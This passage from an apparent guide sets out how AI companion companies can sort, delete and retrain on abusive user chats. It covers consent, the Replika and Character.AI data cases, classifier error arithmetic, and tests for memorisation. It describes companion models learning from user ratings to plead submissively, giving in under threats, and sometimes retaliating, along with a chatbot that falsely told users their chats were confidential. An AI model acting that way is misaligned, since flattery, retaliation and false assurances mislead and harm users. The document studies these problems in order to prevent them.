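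Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, on 20,000 conversations each, took about two hours on a single graphics processor, whereas a trial of how abusing AI companions affects users would need hundreds or thousands of people and many months.

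## Deciding what to keep, delete and train on

A company that stores companion chats has to decide which ones it may use at all before it sorts them by whether the user was abusive. That decision depends on consent, the user's age, retention limits and the law. A company that sorts first will run abuse detectors over conversations it had no right to keep, and may have staff read them. (Detecting abuse during a conversation, so that the companion can respond, is a separate use of the text and needs its own justification.)

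### What the user agreed to

Confiding in a companion does not mean agreeing to have those messages used to train its successor. Scatter Lab blurred a similar distinction when it built Lee Luda from messages people had submitted to its other apps. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent or the need to fulfil a contract, for each use of personal data.

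Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied this law to Replika. In February 2023 it blocked Replika from processing Italians' data, according to its decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025). That June it suspended the block on conditions that included an age check and an easy way for users to object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion. In 2025 it fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. The Garante explained in its announcement, *AI* (2025), that as of 2 February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for using personal data. Luka also had an inadequate privacy policy and no way to check ages, even though it claimed to exclude minors. Its newer age checks were still deficient.

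According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, also titled *AI*, the Garante left the lawfulness of data use over the model's whole life cycle to a separate proceeding. The fine is therefore not a ruling on whether Luka could train on its users' chats. An appeal against the fine was pending when the Garante announced it.

Luka's answers to the Garante show how an abusive exchange could enter training. In May 2023 it said it refined its language model using users' reactions to replies (such as "like", "love" and "offensive"), their ratings of conversations as happy, neutral or sad, and short snippets of chat that put these ratings in context. If a man threatened his Replika and marked its pleading reply "love", the snippet and the reaction would be the kind of preference data that trains a model to plead.

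Luka also argued that users give explicit consent by bringing up sensitive matters spontaneously. The argument is weak, because telling a companion about one's depression shows only a wish to talk about it. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts by Replika users, with their comments. They found that people became attached to the chatbot much as they would to a partner or close friend, and told it about their mental health and sexual preferences. They also report that Replika's privacy policy leaves it to users to withhold sensitive information if they don't want Luka to use it. That is hard in an app that invites people to confide.

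The big assistant companies ask users more directly about training, with exceptions. Under terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI trained on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user switched this off, and Anthropic had users of its consumer apps choose. Anthropic's retention period was up to five years if the user agreed to training and 30 days otherwise. At both companies, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could bring a conversation into training whatever the setting, so a user who opts out and then gives a grovelling reply a thumbs-up may have opted that conversation back in. Anthropic could also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content.

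Companies sometimes avoid the question of consent by calling their data anonymous. Luka told the Garante that nobody could trace its training snippets to a person, because it removed names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers and shuffled the snippets. But intimate text can identify someone even without such identifiers. For example, "My husband walked out the week I closed the island's only pharmacy" contains no names, but many people on the island would know who wrote it.

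In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted draft guidelines on anonymity. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) explains that data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, adds that the same dataset can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A companion company that still holds the user accounts its chat snippets came from would have a weak case for calling those snippets anonymous.

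The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on web scraping matter to developers who collect the abusive transcripts that users post on forums. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a developer who picks up sensitive data incidentally doesn't automatically break the law, but needs safeguards before, during and after training. These include filtering, replacing identifiers, and measures to keep the model from memorising text. An AI companion company should apply at least the same safeguards to its own logs, since its users never chose to publish them.

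### What happens to the logs when a company fails

The terms that protect users now may not bind a future owner of the logs. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell or license all or nearly all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, soon raised privacy concerns about the sale of the chats and called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous", as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The policy allowed personal data to pass to a buyer, and the company had updated it on 1 July, when it was already trying to sell its assets. Meanwhile, the chatbot told users who asked that it was a "safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission. Even a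 clearly worded policy is poor evidence of consent when the chatbot tells users the opposite.

According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), the court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to advise it on users' privacy. Then, on 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The assets included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They also included IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

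The attorneys general said that, under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests. It could use the chats however it wanted, including by reselling them. Yet the old policy had included the line "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The states wanted children's chats and other sensitive data excluded from any sale.

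Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Smalley in October that the old policy would bind the new owner until users consented to a change, which some might do in return for incentives. After reading the proposed terms, the states concluded that it would not. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, similarly reported that the contract required a court order moving the chats without asking users again, and that the contract's privacy promises would end at closing.

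The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind Smirks and Pangs, which a judge approved as lead bidder on 24 November.

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In the same announcement, Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters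 and chat histories, and that no under-18s' accounts or associated data would transfer. As of 5 December, the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' demands. The announcement also includes a general pledge to maintain current privacy standards, but no limit on training with adults' chats and no promise to honour deletion requests. If the company identifies minors by the age they entered, the sale will still include the chats of a 14-year-old who registered as 20. The sale also includes the models. If Character.AI trained any of them on minors' chats, leaving out the accounts won't remove what those models learned.

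Deleting minors' chats earlier would have avoided part of this dispute. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in 2025, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, but a year later it still had chat histories from minors' accounts. Families were suing the company, and a lawsuit can require a company to preserve evidence, but the company can still keep the preserved chats away from its training team and out of any sale.

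The risk scores matter to any company that sorts users by how abusive they are. If it flags an account as abusive, a later owner of the chats can get the flag too, and in the earlier worked example nearly two in three such flags would be wrong. It is safer to flag the conversation than the person, and to erase the flag if a later check clears the user.

A conversation should go forward to sorting only if it passes four tests:

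- The user is an adult, as far as a real age check can tell.
- The user's permission, or another legal basis, covered training when the conversation took place, and the user hasn't withdrawn or objected since.
- The retention period hasn't run out, and the user hasn't asked for deletion.
- The company can remove or change details that would identify the user or the people they talk about.

### Checking the flagged conversations again

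Suppose the 1,000,000 conversations in the earlier example have passed these tests. The classifier flagged 75,500 of them, of which only 27,000 were abusive. The company now runs a second check, reviewing each flagged conversation in full to determine whether the hostile words are the user's own and aimed at the companion. Suppose this check confirms 95 percent of the abusive conversations and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the others.

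| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged, then confirmed | 25,650 | 4,850 | 30,500 |
| Flagged, then cleared | 1,350 | 43,650 | 45,000 |
| Never flagged | 3,000 | 921,500 | 924,500 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 30,500 confirmed conversations, 84 percent are abusive, compared with 36 percent of those the classifier flagged. If the company removes all 30,500, the remaining 969,500 include 4,350 abusive ones, or about 0.45 percent, down from 3 percent. The 45,000 cleared conversations can safely go back, since 3 percent of them are abusive, the same share as in the logs as a whole.

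The 10 percent error rate is the optimistic assumption in this example. The first classifier has already misclassified the 48,500 harmless conversations, so a second that relies on similar clues will misclassify many of them too. If it wrongly confirmed half of them, it would confirm 49,900 conversations in total, and barely half of those would be abusive. The second check therefore needs information that the first lacked, such as the earlier conversation or a story that the user had set up.

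Having people check every conversation would be slow and intrusive. At two minutes each, 75,500 conversations would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and much of the reading would be unpleasant. A language model can do most of the checking if people review a random sample. Reading 500 of the 30,500 would be enough to estimate the share that is abusive to within about three percentage points.

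Finding out how much abuse both checks missed is harder. A random sample of 1,000 never-flagged conversations would contain about three abusive ones, so the whole group could contain anywhere from about 600 to 8,100. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 32 and narrow the range to between 2,000 and 4,200. The company could have a model read this sample too and pass only doubtful cases to people.

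### What to do with an abusive conversation

Deletion is only one of six things a company can do with the conversations it has confirmed.

| Option | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the conversation | The user's privacy, and the next model if deletion comes before training | Evidence for an appeal, and examples for tests and classifiers |
| Keep it but exclude it from training | The next model, and the user's chance to appeal | Practice at answering abuse, and some privacy |
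| Use it only to train abuse classifiers | The companion's own replies, and future users whom a better classifier won't wrongly flag | Privacy, since people usually have to label the text |
| Mask the user's turns | The model from learning to write the insults | Nothing much if the reply was good, but it gives no protection from a bad one |
| Replace the reply with a better one | The model's ability to handle abuse | Staff time, and privacy unless someone rewrites the user's part too |
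| Label the text as abuse | The model's knowledge of what abuse looks like | Reliability, since wrong or missing labels teach the wrong lesson |

Deleting a log works best before a company trains on it, because deleting it afterwards doesn't change the model. But if the company deletes a conversation on the day it warns the user, neither side can later show whether the warning was fair. Keeping the conversation for a short, fixed appeal period and then deleting it deals with both problems.

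If the company only excluded the abusive conversations that its checks caught, the 4,350 they missed would be the only examples of abuse left in the logs, and nobody would have checked the companion's replies in them. If the old companion usually pleaded, the new one would still learn to plead, though from fewer examples. The company therefore also needs to put good examples back in.

A company can train a separate classifier on abusive logs without any risk of making the companion rude, because the classifier doesn't write replies to users. The classifier also needs harmless examples, and the 45,000 cleared conversations are ideal because they are the ones most easily mistaken for abuse. But users who let a company train a chatbot on their conversations may not expect the company's staff to read and label them.

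Loss masking suits conversations in which the companion already answered well. If it grovelled, a person, or a better model under a person's supervision, can write a new reply. But if the companion pleaded in its fifth message and the company replaces that message with a calm one, the user's next message will still respond to the pleading. The simplest fix is to cut the conversation off after the new reply and mask everything before it. The company can also use the old and new replies as a pair in preference training, with the new one marked as preferred.

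Labelling is mainly for pretraining. The developer puts one marker before abusive text and another before ordinary text, so that the model learns to expect abuse only after the first marker. The finished companion always runs with the ordinary marker. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues found that this approach could cut other kinds of unwanted output by up to 90%. They did not test it on companion logs, where every abusive conversation the checks missed would carry the ordinary marker.

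### Dividing up the 30,500

The right number of conversations for each option depends on how often the old companion answered well. The division below is a hypothetical example for a company whose companion often pleaded with users.

| Option | Conversations | Which ones |
|---|---:|---|
| Delete at once | 2,500 | The check revealed a child, or personal details that nobody can safely remove |
| Exclude, then delete after the appeal period | 16,000 | Nothing in the conversation is worth the risk of using it |
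| Train abuse classifiers only | 4,000 | A varied sample, including mistakes by the second check |
| Mask the user's turns | 3,000 | The companion stayed calm and objected briefly |
| Replace the reply | 3,000 | The companion pleaded or joined in, and the abuse is of a common kind |
| Label as abuse | 2,000 | Clear cases, for further pretraining |
| Total | 30,500 | |

More than half the conversations are never used for training. Training the next companion doesn't require 25,650 examples of abuse, and a company could leak or sell any that it keeps. A company that doesn't pretrain its own model may have no use for the labelled conversations and should exclude those too.

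The company would fine-tune on the 969,500 ordinary conversations plus the 6,000 with masked turns or new replies. If people have confirmed that all 6,000 are abusive, abusive conversations make up about 1.1 percent of this set, more than twice the 0.45 percent that remained after removal. The amount of abuse alone is a poor measure of this data, because fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the replies, and the added conversations all have good replies.

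Users' ratings need separate treatment, because removing abusive conversations doesn't change what abusive users prefer. Suppose each abusive conversation contains one vote between a pleading reply and a calm one, and 80 percent of these votes favour pleading. Removing the 30,500 conversations reduces these votes from 30,000 to 4,350, but 80 percent of the remaining votes still favour pleading.

If the company then adds 3,000 comparisons of its own that favour the calm reply, one for each reply it replaced, 3,480 comparisons will favour pleading and 3,870 will favour calm. Under the preference-training formula given earlier, with β at 0.5 and an old model equally likely to give either reply, the new model would plead about 45 percent of the time. It would plead 88 percent of the time if the company had not removed the abusive conversations first. Removal is useful here because it lets a small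 number of good comparisons have more effect.

Even 45 percent is far too high, but counting each of the company's comparisons five times would lower it to about 5 percent. The company could also use software to find threats and pleading in the remaining rated replies, and ignore the votes on those replies. Finding threats and pleading is a narrower task than finding every kind of abuse, and probably an easier one.

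### Whom the mistakes affect

Both checks wrongly flagged the 4,850 harmless conversations among those confirmed, so losing them would remove an unusually large share of the harmless conversations that most resemble abuse, even though they are only 0.5 percent of all the harmless ones.

People who describe abuse they have suffered are the most serious case. If 2,000 users repeat an abuser's words to their companion while describing what happened, and 1,000 of these conversations are among the 4,850, the company loses half its examples of how to comfort such people, even though the total error is tiny.

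Replacing replies could do worse damage. If the company chose its 3,000 conversations at random from the 30,500 without checking them, about 480 wouldn't be abusive. Staff might then write "I'm not going to go along with that" in reply to a woman quoting her ex-husband, and the next companion would learn to rebuke victims for confiding in it. Someone should read each conversation in full before writing a new reply. At two minutes each, the reading would take 100 hours.

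If reviewers mistake fiction for abuse and remove it from the training data, the companion becomes a worse writing partner and may begin objecting to villains. The companion can make fiction easier to identify by asking "Are we still in the story?" during the conversation, so that the log contains the user's answer. That answer isn't always honest, but it is better evidence than a reviewer's guess months later.

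The errors can fall mainly on speakers of one dialect. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. People who insult their friends affectionately may talk to a companion the same way, and a classifier trained on other people's speech will label those insults as abuse.

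An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose speakers of one dialect account for 48,500 of the 970,000 harmless conversations. If the classifier flags 15 percent of theirs and the second check wrongly confirms 20 percent of those, the company removes 1,455 of their conversations, or 3 percent. It removes the other 3,395 from the remaining 921,500, or about 0.4 percent. Because the dialect's speakers lose conversations at about eight times the rate of everyone else, the next companion will handle their dialect less well. Any warnings based on the flags will also fall disproportionately on them. The company should measure error rates separately for each large group of users, with reviewers who know how that group talks. It can use volunteers for this instead of guessing the ethnicity of everyone in the logs.

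Sorting also gives more people a chance to recognise a user. Saubestre told Smalley that many people don't realise how easily detailed chats over several months can identify them. Henriksen and colleagues used posts that were already public, but they still scrambled the quotations in their paper so that nobody could search for the originals, and they did not publish their dataset. A company that sends private chats to an outside labelling firm has more reason to be careful.

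The safest way to prepare conversations for training is to rewrite the user's part as well. A writer can keep the pattern, such as a threat followed by an apology the next morning, while changing the job, the town, the children and the wording. This loses some of the natural language of abuse, but it also protects the people the user talks about, such as an ex-wife who never agreed to share the medical history he recounts.

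### Testing the trained model

After training, the company should compare the new companion with the old one and with a copy trained without the 8,000 conversations the company masked, rewrote or labelled. If the copy does as well as the new companion, the company can leave those conversations out next time. The tests should be long conversations in the app's usual style, where bad habits from fine-tuning are most likely to appear.

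To test how the new model replies to abuse, staff can write scenarios with single insults, threats of deletion, sexual degradation and insults that continue over many turns. The model should object briefly and stay calm. Each scenario needs a similar but harmless counterpart, such as a user quoting an abuser or writing a torture scene, because a model that objects to everything would pass the abusive scenarios. Some scenarios should combine an insult with a sign of suicidal despair, to test whether the companion addresses the danger before the insult.

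Submissiveness can appear without any abuse. Testers can tell the companion that a correct answer is wrong, demand an apology for something it didn't do, or threaten to leave unless it agrees with them, then count how often it gives in. They should repeat the same threats with different user histories, including one in which the user has rewarded pleading for weeks, because tests on typical users can miss the kind of targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues found.

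These tests need many prompts. If the old companion pleads in response to 5 percent of threats and the new one to 8 percent, testers need about 1,060 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Different scenarios are more useful than minor variations on the same one, because a model tends to give similar answers to near-identical prompts.

Tests for hostility should check whether the model insults, threatens or retaliates against abusive users, and whether it is cruel in ordinary conversations about friends, work or politics. Even if the model retaliates in none of 1,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, an app with 30,000 abusive conversations would have 90 in which the companion attacks someone who may already be unstable.

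Testers also need to check whether the model repeats private text. They can give it the first half of a conversation from the training data and see whether it continues with the user's exact words, then do the same with conversations it never saw. If it reproduces long passages only from the training data, it has memorised them. Masking the user's turns reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still learns to produce the replies, and these often repeat what the user said, as in "I'm sorry that Marta took the children to Lyon."

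A more sensitive test, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, is to plant invented secrets in the data before training. The company might add a made-up user whose locker code is a random six-digit number, once in a user's turn and once in a companion's reply. After training, testers have the model score all 1,000,000 possible codes by how likely it finds them, and calculate

exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

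If the model has learned nothing about the code, the code will rank near the middle on average, for an exposure of about 1. If the code ranks first, its exposure is about 20, and the model has probably memorised real users' details in the same way. The company should then remove the memorised conversations and retrain from an earlier version of the model, because deleting the logs at that point would leave the private text in the model.
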